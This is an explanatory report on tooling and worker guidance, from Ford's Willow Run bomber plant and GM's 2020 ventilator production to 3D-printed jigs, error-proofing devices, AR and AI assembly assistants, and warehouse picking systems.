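Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, needed tens of thousands of tools to make one product. Most of the dates below come from *Chronology*, a list of events in a book about the plant. The output figures come from *Willow Run's Glory Days*, by Sherman and Shackman.

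| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1941 | Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, visits Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego and sketches a plan to build a B-24 bomber every hour |
| 21 February 1941 | The Army Air Corps issues letters of intent |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
| November 1941 | Production of parts begins |
| 10 September 1942 | The plant completes its first B-24 |
| December 1942 | Output for the year reaches 56 aircraft |
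| January 1943 | Monthly output is 31 |
| 5 April 1943 | Ford agrees to move some work to subcontractors |
| June 1943 | Monthly output is 190, and employment peaks at 42,506 |
| March 1944 | Monthly output reaches 453, about one aircraft an hour |

Other accounts give slightly different dates. Weber's *A Historical Perspective* (2001) dates the first aircraft to 1 October 1942, and The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates the record month to April 1944. The dates in the table put the first aircraft almost 17 months after groundbreaking and full rate about 18 months after that.

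William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who helped run war production, had predicted something close to that for American industry. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, he expected it to take 18 months to get machine tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Time magazine expected new aircraft plants to reach quantity production sooner, within 12 to 18 months.

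#### Design and toolmaking

Much of the early work was thinking. Trainor, in *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II*, writes that about a thousand tool designers worked around the clock, seven days a week, for almost a year. Sherman and Shackman put the number at 900. By either count, the design labor was several times what a faster drawing program alone could remove today, because the designers also had to work out what to make.

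Consolidated's drawings were incomplete and contradicted each other, and only its foremen knew some of the missing information. Ford sent teams of 70 engineers and draftsmen back and forth to San Diego for six months. It also had two bombers flown to Michigan, where workers took them apart so that the designers could draw about 30,000 components. An AI could have produced the drawings faster, but somebody would still have had to dismantle and measure the aircraft and question the foremen.

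The designers also changed the product. Consolidated made one landing-gear pivot from half a dozen steel tubes and flat plates. Nearly a hundred welds held it together, and an inspector had to X-ray each one. Ford replaced it with three large castings. The change removed most of the skilled welding from the part, but it required patterns, molds and a foundry.

Trainor counts 1,600 machine tools and 11,000 fixtures, some 60 feet tall. Sherman and Shackman add more than 30,000 metal stamping dies, the number that eight or nine car model changes would require. That is about 28 dies a day, even when spread over the whole period from groundbreaking to full-rate production. At that volume, the capacity of the die shops matters as much as the time one die takes, and the shops could not have made every die as a five-day rush job.

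#### Steel dies and changing designs

Sorensen chose hard steel dies like those Ford used for car bodies, although aircraft makers used softer metal. Trainor writes that the steel damaged the aluminum, so Ford had to throw out and redesign dies and machine tools at a cost of millions of dollars. The Henry Ford museum, however, says the steel dies proved more precise, longer lasting and perfectly safe. Both could be right if the first dies failed and the corrected ones worked, which would make this a costly case of tryout and correction. Neither account gives the number of dies Ford scrapped.

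The Army and Consolidated controlled the aircraft's design, and their changes caused Ford further trouble. According to Trainor, the B-24 went through more improvements to performance and safety than any other American warplane, because crews kept discovering in combat what it lacked. A hand builder could fit a new part to the next aircraft, but Ford often had to alter the tools and the assembly line first. A set of dies that had taken months to make could become obsolete before it had produced many parts.

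In early 1943 the two sides agreed that Willow Run would build more predictable designs and leave many changes to the modification centers described earlier. This protected the tooling by keeping the design stable, but it added a second, less efficient stage of production. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, the Army used 28 such centers during the war, and they employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. That was more than Willow Run itself employed. The Army waited until the summer of 1944, when output was secure, before it risked moving more of the changes back to the assembly line.

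#### How much of the delay was tooling

The plant also had trouble finding and keeping workers. It stood some 30 miles from Detroit's workforce, with too little housing nearby. Few of the people Ford hired had ever been in a factory, so it built a school on the site. In a typical month, as many workers quit as joined. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reports that members of the Senate's Truman Committee, which investigated war production, blamed the delay on both the shortage of workers and design changes. Edsel Ford, the company's president, told them that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces.

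*The Production Record* notes that Ford started production later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. Existing firms could begin with the methods they had and improve them, while Ford tried to set up a complete assembly line from the start. The line worked well once it was running. Sherman and Shackman say the price of a B-24 fell from $238,000 to $137,000, and Weber says it fell from $379,000 to $216,000, a drop of a little over 40% in both cases.

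By then the Army needed fewer B-24s. In September 1944 Ford was planning to make 650 a month when the government cut the order sharply, because it needed the newer B-29 for the war against Japan. Willow Run built 8,685 bombers, including kits for other plants to assemble. That was plenty of volume to pay for the tooling, but the plant reached full output only a few months before demand fell.

### Car plants and ventilators in 2020

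When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, governments asked car makers to help build ventilators. General Motors (GM) first spoke to Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, on 17 March. The rest of the timetable comes from General Motors (2020). GM approached its suppliers on 20 March and within 72 hours had plans to obtain every part. Crews began preparing a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 25 March, and production started on 14 April, four weeks after the first call.

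Reaching high volume took longer. Fortune (2020) reported in March that GM expected to make 10,000 ventilators a month from mid-April, but two weeks later GM promised only a little over 600 for April. According to Inside INdiana Business' *GM, Ventec Complete Order for 30K Ventilators*, the partners finished the government's order of 30,000 in 154 days, an average of just under 6,000 a month. That was still far more than the roughly 200 a month Ventec had made before the pandemic, according to Siemens.

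#### The value of an existing design

GM copied a ventilator that already worked. The British government's Ventilator Challenge allows a comparison because it paid some teams to design ventilators from scratch and others to modify existing products, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

The National Audit Office (2020) reports that the programme received more than 5,000 offers of help and funded work on 18 devices. It eventually bought four models, one adapted from an anaesthesia machine and three already on the market. A manufacturer told the auditors that a ventilator with several modes normally takes five to seven years to go from concept to market. The medicines regulator estimated that approval alone could take 18 to 24 months.

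Even the existing designs came too late for the first peak. In mid-March the government set a target of 30,000 ventilators in two weeks, which officials later said was meant to "wake up the industry". The challenge had produced about 200 by mid-April, 12,300 by the end of June and 15,100 by 3 August.

Teams that scaled up existing ventilator designs finished before teams that developed new ones. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre concluded that scaling up had worked better than new designs by talented teams who did not know ventilators. But demand fell during the spring, and the Cabinet Office believed that five of the devices it dropped, three of them new designs, could have met the standards if the health service had needed them. Some of the new designs might therefore have succeeded with a few more months of work.

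#### Suppliers and skilled staff

A Ventec ventilator has about 700 components from 80 suppliers, and GM assigned 80 people to organize them, according to Modern Machine Shop. ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators* argues that their supplier networks gave GM and Ford a head start. It notes that workers assembled ventilators at benches with hand tools, so GM needed far fewer dies than Ford's 30,000. Suppliers already had much of the equipment to make the parts, and firms such as Die-Tech made the tools that were missing.

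Skilled people did much of the preparation. A union official told EV Design & Manufacturing that electricians and other skilled trades worked 13 hours a day, seven days a week, for three weeks to convert the space at a Ford plant in Michigan that was also switching to ventilators. In Kokomo, GM could not send ventilators down the line without equipment to test them. BioPharma Dive reports that an outside engineering firm had to supply 141 test systems within five weeks, and that GM often sent a chartered jet to collect them. Engineers also had to redesign some ventilators because of parts shortages.

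GM started at Kokomo with a finished design, a building, suppliers with their own equipment, and a product with a small fraction of a bomber's parts, so its four weeks there do not mean that industry can now tool up 18 times as fast as Willow Run did. The case is better evidence of how quickly people can copy a process than of how quickly they can invent one. An AI that helped a firm find suppliers and read an existing design might speed up that kind of conversion considerably.

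### What printing replaces

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers directly from a computer model. A shop that owns one can make a jig overnight and print a corrected version the next night. This reduces the time spent waiting for a toolmaker, machining the jig and correcting it, but not the time spent deciding what to make.

GM printed some of its tooling for the ventilators. One of its managers said in Plastics Technology's *GM Using Stratasys 3D Printing Systems for Ventilator Tooling Production* that his team's task was to see what it could print "instead of having to fabricate metal tooling". When GM needed more capacity, it could send jobs to a service run by Stratasys, which made the printers. But GM had a model to follow, because Ventec, the original ventilator manufacturer, already knew which parts needed holding and where. According to Stratasys, GM reverse-engineered the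 data for its fixtures from Ventec.

Neither source says how long the metal tools replaced by printed ones took to make or what they cost, and Stratasys has a commercial interest because it sells 3D printers. Robotics 24/7's *At GM, 3D Printing is on the Fast Track* describes printing tools for pre-production vehicles. This makes economic sense even without those figures, because each tool has to make only a few parts and the design will probably change before the tool wears out.

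In 2016 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, printed a much larger tool for Boeing. It was 17.5 feet long and designed to hold the wing skin of the 777X airliner while workers trimmed and drilled it. Printing took about 30 hours, whereas Boeing said a metal version usually took three months to manufacture. These figures probably don't cover the same steps, since the 30 hours leave out design and any finishing, while the three months may include time in a supplier's queue. The laboratory announced the result before Boeing had used the tool in production, so the comparison doesn't show whether a printed tool lasts as long as a metal one.

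Another Oak Ridge project gives a better idea of durability. The laboratory printed molds for the concrete facade of an apartment tower in Brooklyn, using plastic filled with carbon fiber. Each could make about 200 castings, compared with 15 to 20 for a wooden mold. A job with 600 identical castings would need three printed molds or 30 to 40 wooden ones, so printing saves much carpentry even if a printed mold takes as long to make as a wooden one. But concrete is an easy material for a plastic mold because it sets without much heat or pressure.

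### Strength, wear, heat and accuracy

Printed plastic is much weaker than steel, especially between its layers, and a clamp that pulls the layers apart can split a jig. The plastic also wears quickly. A drill would soon enlarge a plastic guide hole, so shops press hardened steel bushings into printed drill jigs, and the plastic only has to hold the bushings in the right place.

Even that is harder than it sounds, because plastic expands as it warms. ABS, a common printing plastic, grows by roughly 90 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, and steel by about 12 millionths. Suppose two holes in the steel plate described at the start are 300 mm apart. If the workshop is ten degrees warmer than when somebody checked the jig, the bushings in an ABS jig will have moved about 0.27 mm farther apart, which alone exceeds the 0.2 mm tolerance for tight work with a drill jig. In a steel jig,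 the distance would grow by about 0.04 mm, and the plate would grow with the jig. Carbon fiber reduces the expansion, and a shop can also machine a large print to its final size, though this brings back some of the work that printing was supposed to avoid.

Heat is a bigger problem in molds. Molten plastic enters an injection mold under pressure at 200°C or more, and the mold has to carry the heat away before the part can come out. A printed plastic mold conducts heat less than a hundredth as well as a steel one, so each part takes longer to cool. Printed plastic molds typically last for dozens or hundreds of parts, while a good steel mold can make hundreds of thousands. Printed metal molds avoid much of this but cost more and usually need machining on critical surfaces.

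Printing therefore helps most with jigs, fixtures and short runs. If a printed jig costs a twentieth as much as a machined one, it pays for itself after a twentieth as many parts, provided it lasts that long and is accurate enough. This can make redesign worth the money for a firm that makes 50 of something. Printing would have helped less at Willow Run, where the dies had to press thousands of identical parts.

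### Working out which jig to make

Even with a 3D printer, someone has to decide how the jig should hold the part. According to Weber, the hardest job for Willow Run's engineers was developing a fixture that could quickly and accurately join the fuselage to a 55-foot section of wing.

A rigid part can slide along three axes and turn around three axes, so a fixture has to stop six movements. Three supports under the part stop it from moving down or tilting. Two stops along one side keep it from sliding that way or rotating on its supports, and one stop at the end prevents the last slide. Clamps then hold the part against the supports and stops.

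The positions of the stops affect accuracy. Suppose the two side stops are a distance d apart and a metal chip of thickness e gets caught at one of them. The part turns by an angle of about e/d, and a hole at a distance D from the other stop moves by

error = e × D / d

A chip 0.05 mm thick causes an error of 0.2 mm, the whole tolerance, when the stops are 50 mm apart and the hole is 200 mm away. Moving the stops 200 mm apart reduces the error to 0.05 mm. A designer also has to leave room for the drill and for falling chips, keep the clamps from bending the part, and make sure a novice can't load it backwards.

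Much of this is a search through possible positions, using calculations like the one above, which suits a computer. Researchers have partly automated it, along with assembly planning. Fabrica, a system that an MIT-led team presented in 2025, starts from computer models of the parts. It works out which parts have to go on before others, chooses a sequence, plans how two robot arms should grip and move each part, and generates a fixture that holds the parts in known positions for the robots. In tests on real robots, 80% of the assembly steps succeeded.

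An 80% success rate per step is low for a long job. If each step succeeded or failed independently, only about a third of five-step assemblies would finish without a failure. But the figure is a poor measure of how good the fixtures are, because it covers the whole system, including the robots' ability to push parts together, and a person could often complete a step that a robot fails. The figure is also from 2025, and more capable AI has appeared since.

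Fabrica's fixtures have an easier task than most factory tooling. They hold loose parts ready for a robot to pick up, and do not have to resist a cutting tool or stop a tired worker from inserting a part upside down. Software that designed fixtures for novices would have to predict their mistakes as well as the forces on the part. It could learn about some of those mistakes from tryouts in which people used a printed version and the design was changed overnight. A shop with a printer could run many more such trials than one that had to machine each jig from steel.

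## Experiments with error-proofing devices, picking lights and augmented reality

A designer who has watched novices try out a fixture knows some of the mistakes they make, but still has to find a way to stop them. Shigeo Shingo, who formalized error-proofing, classified the devices for this by what they check. The drill jig for a plate with six holes could use all three of his types:

- A contact device checks a part's shape or position. A pin in the jig that fits a notch in one corner of the plate stops the plate from seating the wrong way round.
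- A fixed-count device checks the number of parts or repetitions. A counter could keep the clamp locked until the drill has come down six times.
- A required-sequence device checks the order of the steps. A switch could keep the drill from starting until the clamp has closed.

Shingo also distinguished devices that block an error from devices that only warn of it. The pin works even when the novice is tired, but a buzzer depends on somebody hearing it, understanding it and acting. When a blocking device such as a counter breaks, it can stop good work as well as bad. A warning may be enough where an error is rare and easy to correct.

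### The switch with a missing spring

One of Shingo's best-known examples, from *Zero Quality Control* (1986), is a small switch with two push buttons and a spring under each. Workers at Yamada Electric occasionally left out a spring. Their managers told them to be more careful, but this helped only for a while. The workers took springs from a box that held so many that it looked the same whether they had used one or two.

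Shingo had workers put two springs in a small dish before assembling each switch. If they finished a switch and saw a spring still in the dish, they knew they had left it out. Shingo reported that workers stopped omitting springs.

Unlike telling the workers to be careful, which was instruction, the dish redesigned the task so that nobody had to remember whether the second spring had gone in. It is a fixed-count device that warns without blocking. A worker could still ignore the leftover spring or put only one in the dish. A fixture that released the switch only when a sensor detected an empty dish would block the first error but not the second. The dish cost almost nothing and needed no toolmaker, so it would have paid for itself even on a small order.

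### Before-and-after figures from factories

Most of the evidence that error-proofing devices reduce defects consists of uncontrolled reports from the plants that installed them. Shingo liked to cite a Matsushita washing-machine plant where an assembly line of 23 workers went a month without a defect in 1977. Such reports don't compare the line with a similar one without the devices. They also seldom give separate defect rates for inexperienced workers, so they are poor evidence about novices.

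Managers tend to install a device after a bad spell, when the defect rate would probably have fallen anyway. A short run can also make a device look effective when it isn't. If workers leave a spring out of one switch in 500 and the device changes nothing, there is still about a 14% chance that a run of 1,000 switches will contain no omissions. That chance falls to 5% with a run of about 1,500 switches.

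When a device blocks an error, how it works is often better evidence that it is effective than statistics are. A plate that cannot fit into the jig backwards will not be drilled backwards, whoever loads it. The effect of a warning depends on how people respond to it, so warnings need to be tested in trials.

### Lights, projectors, headsets and torque tools

Electronic devices can apply some of the same ideas to products that change too often for purpose-built jigs. A pick-to-light system has a lamp on each parts bin. The lamp for the next part comes on, the worker takes the part, and a button or a sensor across the mouth of the bin triggers the next lamp. Warehouses use similar lights, or a synthetic voice, to direct people along the shelves.

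A projector above a workbench can cast an outline onto the spot where a part should go. Augmented reality (AR) headsets overlay arrows, text or animations on the wearer's view of the bench. Some of these systems only display the steps, and the worker presses a button or pedal to move on. Others use a camera to check that the worker has reached into the right bin.

A connected torque tool gets its settings from a computer. Torque is the twisting force on a bolt, and too little or too much can make a joint fail. The controller can set the torque, count the tightened bolts and hold the product at the station until the count is complete. If it also tracks the tool's position, it can make the worker tighten the bolts in a set order.

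| Device | Can the worker still make the error? | Place between instruction and redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Projector or headset that only displays steps | Yes, and the system will not notice | Instruction |
| Picking light with a hand sensor | Yes, but a signal follows | Instruction plus a warning device |
| Bins with lids that open one at a time | Not by reaching into the wrong bin | Redesign |
| Torque tool that locks until it is on the right bolt | Not by tightening bolts in the wrong order | Redesign |

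Most of these devices show workers which part to use, where to put it and when. They do little for a novice who cannot start a screw straight or feel when a connector has seated. The torque tool does more, because it measures how tight the bolt is, which workers would otherwise have to judge by feel. In the wartime lesson on tying a lamp cord, for example, learners had to pull the wire to find out how tight "snug" was.

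### What someone has to prepare

If a bin is filled with the wrong part, the light above it directs every worker to that part, so somebody has to keep the bins correct. Somebody also has to write the list of steps, install the sensors and update everything when the product changes. Chinichian and Palm (2026), in *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality*, conclude that the cost of this work matters more than the price of the headsets. Both work for MixedForm and draw partly on the company's experience with industrial AR.

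Systems that recognize parts need still more preparation. In *Augmented Assembly* (2026), Kyaw, Ma and colleagues describe a headset that draws a box around the next component and a red outline where it should go. To train the software to recognize 15 types of 3D-printed components, they generated about 16,000 artificial images from computer models of each type. Eight types of LEGO brick took about 9,000 images.

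That work on the software can replace work at the bench, such as sorting parts. When the team that built the system timed itself assembling a LEGO sculpture, it needed 32 minutes 11 seconds with unsorted bricks, 25 minutes 54 seconds with sorted ones, and 12 minutes 39 seconds with the headset, which located unsorted bricks. Sorting alone saved about a fifth of the time. These were demonstrations, not trials with novices.

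AI can also make instructions faster to write. *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026) describes a system that derives the steps, and the orders in which they may be done, from a video of an expert doing the job. One recording was enough to produce useful guidance, so making the guide took about as much effort as doing the job once. That would remove much of the fixed cost of instruction in the break-even formula. But the firm would still need to record an expert, and the system did not yet detect mistakes as they happened.

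### Tightening bolts in the right order

Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues (2025) report the most striking result in favor of these devices in *Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening Using a Connected Torque Wrench*. They asked 34 members of a French research laboratory to tighten screws on a grid with 50 holes and a flange with 13. Each person tightened screws 20 times with paper instructions and 20 times with AR, in a set order and at two torque levels. Half started with paper and half with AR.

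With paper instructions, participants read a diagram, set the torque in a smartphone app, tightened the screws and wrote down the results. With AR, a headset showed an arrow at the next screw. Cameras tracked the wrench, and the computer sent it the right torque for the screw it was on and recorded the results.

The average time fell from 10 minutes 23 seconds to 5 minutes 39 seconds. With paper instructions, 23 of the 34 people made at least one error: 47% tightened screws in the wrong order, 29% chose a wrong screw and 9% forgot to change the torque. Nobody made an error with AR. If each tightening carried the same independent risk of error, a risk of about 5.5% would be enough for two-thirds of people to make at least one error in 20 tightenings. Paper instructions therefore usually worked for any single screw, but the small risks added up, as they did in the 22-step drilling job.

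The result is less clear-cut because the researchers excluded data from occasions when the software crashed or the headset shifted on a wearer's head. Both problems caused errors that would still matter in a factory. Participants also paid less attention to the torque when they used AR. When the cameras lost track of the wrench, some people tightened the same screw again and occasionally overtightened it. The wrench signaled with a sound, a vibration and a red light when it reached the set torque, but it did not stop them from pulling harder.

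Much of the time saved came from having the computer set the wrench and fill in the form, which workers had previously done themselves. The trial therefore compared a redesigned task with the old one, not just two ways of giving the same instructions. The researchers chose participants who were familiar with mechanical assembly rather than novices, to match the knowledge of assembly-line operators, and only 12% had never used a torque wrench.

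### Surgical instruments: faster but not more accurate

Li, Kreimeier and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly*, tested AR on scrub nurses doing their own job. Scrub nurses hand instruments to a surgeon and often have to assemble them first from trays of similar-looking parts. In a simulated knee replacement, 29 nurses did one part of the operation with a paper manual and another with an AR headset. Each part involved 25 to 30 components. The headset marked the next component in its tray and played an animation of how to fit it. The nurses used a foot pedal to move between steps.

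AR saved an average of 4.76 minutes, or 21.3%, which implies that the work took about 22 minutes with paper. The nurses also rated the mental effort much lower with AR, at 43 out of 100 instead of 76. But the number of errors did not change significantly.

The difference between the two trials is consistent with Shingo's distinction between showing and checking. The nurses' headset showed them what to do but did not check that they had done it. The bolt system compared the wrench's position with the next screw in the sequence and set the torque accordingly. But the tasks also differed. The order of screws on a grid is arbitrary and easy to lose track of while writing on a form, whereas surgical parts often fit together in only one way and the nurses knew the general procedure. A trial would have to use the same task with and without the check to separate these explanations.

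The headset helped nurses who had used the instrument set only a few times, but the benefit disappeared somewhere between four and six previous uses. Of the 29 nurses in the sample, 22 had used the set three times or fewer.

### Three days at a projector bench in a car plant

Few trials last long enough to show what happens as people learn. An exception is *Working with Augmented Reality?* (2017), in which Markus Funk and colleagues installed a projector and a depth camera above a workplace at a car manufacturer. The camera tracked where workers reached and what they had assembled, and the projector showed the next step. The study ran for 11 full workdays, and each participant used the system for at least three of them. The untrained workers learned the job, but the experienced workers' performance got worse.

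Such a study can only have included a handful of people, so it does not reliably estimate the size of either effect. But the direction of the effects agrees with other research. *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (2023) reviews earlier trials and finds that the benefits often fade with repetition. It concludes that most such systems are useful for training new employees but not necessarily for experienced workers' daily use. An expert who already knows the next step gains nothing from seeing it and may have to wait for the system.

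This means that guidance saves time only while a worker is learning a product, whereas a jig saves time on every unit. Suppose guidance saves a newcomer five minutes on each of the first five units and nothing afterwards. The total saving is 25 minutes, whether that person makes ten units or 10,000. A jig that saves one minute per unit has saved more by the 26th. Guidance is therefore worth most where products change constantly or workers do not stay long, which is also where it is hard to recover the cost of a jig.

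Projectors seem to be at least as good as headsets for bench work. *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) describes research in which people worked faster and made fewer errors with projected instructions than with smart glasses. In another study it summarizes, projection also outperformed printed pictures on both measures as assemblies became more complex. Some of this research took place in workshops for people with cognitive impairments, for whom remembering the steps may be much of the difficulty.

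### Cameras that check each step

An error-proofing device has to be designed for a specific mistake. A camera with suitable software could in principle detect many mistakes without a sensor for each. In the 3D-printed demonstration by Kyaw and colleagues, the headset showed a red cross for 91.8% of wrong picks and confirmed 96.2% of right ones. That is good performance for a system without switches or lids, but it would give no warning for about eight of every 100 wrong picks, while a lid that stayed shut would prevent all 100.

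*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complete checking system on eight research-institute employees with no assembly experience. The employees assembled and dismantled a pneumatic piston 70 times in all, under an overhead camera. In some trials the screen showed full guidance, including a video of an expert. In others it showed a table of steps, or little more than the name of the current step and whether the worker had passed it.

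People made fewer jerky movements and brief stops with full guidance. The study found no difference in completion time or the number of failed steps after adjusting for practice and other factors, but eight people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Checking continued in the background in all three conditions, so the trial measured the value of the display, not of the checks. In every condition, the experimenters also intervened about once every two steps to clarify, correct or move the software on by hand.

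The camera system failed to detect 11 events in 677 recorded steps, or 1.6%. These were mostly cases in which it missed that someone had started or finished something, so the figure is not the share of mistakes it missed. Its accuracy in checking part orientation varied widely. It was about 96% accurate in checking whether the piston's front and rear covers were the right way up. In testing, it classified the piston rod as correct, sideways or reversed with 28.5% accuracy, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

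A product designer could solve the rod problem without a camera by shaping one end so that the rod fits only the right way. Fau and colleagues cite a study of copier assembly in which difficult part shapes, awkward insertion directions and unstable parts accounted for up to 20% of defects. Software that monitors the worker does not change these features of the product.

### AI assistants that watch and respond

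Newer assistants use general AI models that can interpret video and talk, so they need much less preparation for each product. People seem to want these assistants to check their work more than to give directions. For *RegulAR*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) first watched six people do unfamiliar tasks with static instructions and an AI model they could question. Participants often paused because they were unsure whether they had done a step correctly, not because they had forgotten the next one. The team then built a headset system that maps how steps depend on each other so it can explain how a mistake will affect later ones. Twelve users said it helped them recover from errors better than an ordinary AI model did, though this result reflects their opinion rather than a count of errors prevented.

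Detecting mistakes is still much harder for such models than giving instructions. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 out of 100 for giving the next instruction and 20 for pointing out errors. It stayed silent at about 35% of the moments that needed a response, and spoke at just over half of the moments when it should have said nothing. The paper says that the model missed 22% of the moments that needed a response, but that figure is a share of all the moments tested, including the more than a third that called for silence.

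Even for those results, the researchers gave the model a correct record of everything the assistant should have said so far. When Gemini 3 Pro had to rely on its own earlier remarks, in a sample of 100 videos, it stayed silent at about 63% of the moments that needed a response. An early misunderstanding can therefore spoil the guidance for the rest of a job.

Google and others have released newer models since, but the problem remained in a November 2026 test of assistants that watch live video. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 videos of everyday situations, with 555 moments when a person needed help. A response counted only if it was both correct and on time. Gemini 3.8 Live managed this at 3.4% of the moments, compared with an average of 62% for four human volunteers. At most of the other moments, it gave no reply. When the researchers instead asked it multiple-choice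 questions about what an assistant should say, it answered 78% correctly, so it could often recognize the right help but usually failed to offer it unprompted.

JoyAI, the model with the best coverage, got 20% of the moments right by talking almost constantly. It spoke during all 110 videos in which nobody needed help. Reminding models of their task could raise the share of correct interventions by 17 percentage points, but it also led to nearly five unwanted remarks for every minute they should have been silent.

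*Omni-Life* is only an indirect guide to assembly work. Just 29 of the 555 moments called for feedback on how someone was doing something, and AI generated more than two-thirds of the videos. It does include a video of a person building a toy car. One assistant addressed the person within the first second, but failed to correct them when they attached an arm wrongly about 20 seconds later.

#### A timer that outscored the models

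Scores on such tests can also make models look better than they are. In *Speak When You See It* (2026), Chen compared published results with a timer that doesn't use the video. It raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and marks the step finished at 30 seconds. On one set of recordings, Ego-MC-Bench, the timer scored 0.373 for detecting mistakes, while the best published model scored 0.27. The measure combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that were right, and a perfect score is 1. The timer did well because the test accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the mistake, and an alarm set for a typical moment is often that close.

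The timer would be useless in practice because it interrupts every step and confirmed no correct steps in time. Chen ran a recent model, Qwen3.8-Max, on the same recordings, and it did better overall, scoring 0.324 for mistakes and confirming 38% of correct steps in time.

Chen then trained a small model to rely on visible evidence instead of elapsed time. Given two moments equally far into a step, one with the step finished and one with it unfinished, the model ranked them correctly at least 90% of the time. For moments with and without a mistake, it was correct 75% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A finished step usually leaves something to see, but a loose connector can look the same as a tight one. A contact device or a torque sensor measures the connection directly.

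Frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely during each step. Chen's training reduced the share of checks that raised a false alarm from 18% to 7%. A one-minute step checked every five seconds gets 12 checks. If each had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, 58% of correctly done steps would still trigger at least one. Earlier studies that Chen cites found that people who get false or repeated alerts become less likely to act on the next one, so workers would gradually come to ignore the device.

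#### How often human instructors step in

A good instructor adjusts how much they say to each learner. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, studied recordings of human instructors who watched a learner's camera feed and gave advice by voice. In one set of recordings, where learners had received the recipe beforehand and mostly worked at their own pace, the instructor needed to speak after only 12.9% of completed steps. The figure was 65.9% in the other set, where learners relied on the instructor for each step.

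The tasks also differed, so the recipe may not explain the whole gap. Still, a written list of steps probably leaves a live assistant with less to say, and so with fewer chances to speak at the wrong moment. An AI assistant might work better if it supplements a good instruction sheet instead of replacing it.

### Hazards, and trials that last an hour

A display can hold a worker's attention and draw it away from danger, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. Chinichian and Palm report that it gets worse when the overlay sits in the middle of the view and the task is demanding. No widely accepted standard exists for testing industrial AR for this effect.

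Camacho-Fidalgo, Judkins and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays on Workers' Safety*, measured the danger more directly. They built a copy of a ship's machinery room, with sensors on hazards such as low hatches, pipes and simulated oil spills. Sixty people did inspection tasks there, guided by a remote human expert through one of two headsets or a smartphone. Those wearing the Trimble XR10, which places virtual panels in the room, hit their heads an average of 7.2 times at one hatch, against about three for phone users. They also hit their knees more often at another hatch.

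The second headset, which has a small screen below one eye, did not differ significantly from the phone on these measures. The three groups also did not differ in how well they remembered the hazards. Some of the extra knocks may have happened because people sometimes left a virtual panel behind and had to go back through a hatch to fetch it. The result is therefore evidence against one design of headset in a cramped space more than against AR in general.

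Other trials took place at a fixed bench, where such accidents can hardly happen. Headsets also lose track of their position more easily in a large building. Chinichian and Palm cite a factory test in which commercial tracking software misjudged its position by an average of about 17 metres in an area of 1,600 square metres, an error large enough to make a guiding arrow worse than no arrow.

Many of the test subjects have been students and laboratory staff, and the task is often a LEGO model or a small mechanism that takes minutes to assemble. In most of the trials described here, the people who built the system also ran the test. Chinichian and Palm find fairly consistent evidence that AR guidance reduces time and errors compared with instructions on paper or a screen. But nearly all of it comes from small, short laboratory studies, few of which measure the output of a whole production line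 or what people remember months later. Novices who do well when following AR arrows may not have learned the job, and a firm that depends on the arrows has to keep the system running.

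## Warehouses where software directs the workers

Warehouses are the largest current example of software directing manual work, and they have run this way for years. Amazon has more than a million operations employees at over 2,000 sites, although not all of them pick or pack goods. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), these employees now work alongside more than a million robots. Much of the best evidence comes from Amazon and Alibaba, the largest online retailer in China.

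### One order, one instruction at a time

As Allgor, Cezik and Chen (2023) describe in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers*, when a customer orders from Amazon, software sends the order to a warehouse with a deadline for picking it. About once a minute, another program plans which items people should pick over the next few tens of minutes, from which shelves and at which workstations. The warehouse follows only the first minute of each plan before the program makes a new one, which can include orders that have just arrived.

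When a customer orders a book and a charger, a wheeled robot drives under the shelf unit that holds the book, lifts the unit and carries it to a worker at the edge of the robots' area. The worker takes the book and sends it on. Someone else may pick the charger later, from another shelf at another station. Both items go to a wall of shelves, where the first waits in a space reserved for that order until the other arrives, so neither picker needs to know what else the customer bought.

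The worker usually gets each instruction from a screen or a handheld scanner, then scans the item's barcode. If the barcode is wrong, the system rejects the item. Many warehouses without robots use voice picking instead. A headset reads out a numbered location, and the worker walks there and reads back a short check number posted on the shelf. The headset gives the quantity to pick only after this check. Voice picking leaves both hands free, but the check number confirms only the location, so the worker can still pick the wrong product if it was put on that shelf. The picking lights described earlier give the same kind of instruction.

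Each scan or spoken reply also records the time, so the data that track an order show how fast each person works. Managers can compare that pace with a target without the supervisor and watch that Taylor needed to time one man loading pig iron.

### Why one line is enough

A warehouse worker can act on a one-line instruction because other people have already removed most of the decisions from the job:

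| What a worker once had to know or judge | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Where a product is | Numbered locations, or a robot that brings the shelf |
| Whether it is the right product | A barcode on every item |
| Which order to work on next | A schedule that software keeps updating |
| Which box to use | A packing program and standard box sizes |
| How much tape to cut | A machine that dispenses it |

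Amazon's warehouse workers put new stock wherever a shelf has space, so the same product ends up in many places. In an ordinary stockroom, pickers get faster as they learn where things are. At Amazon that knowledge would be out of date within days, so a newcomer is at less of a disadvantage. For the same reason, nobody could fill orders for long if the software failed.

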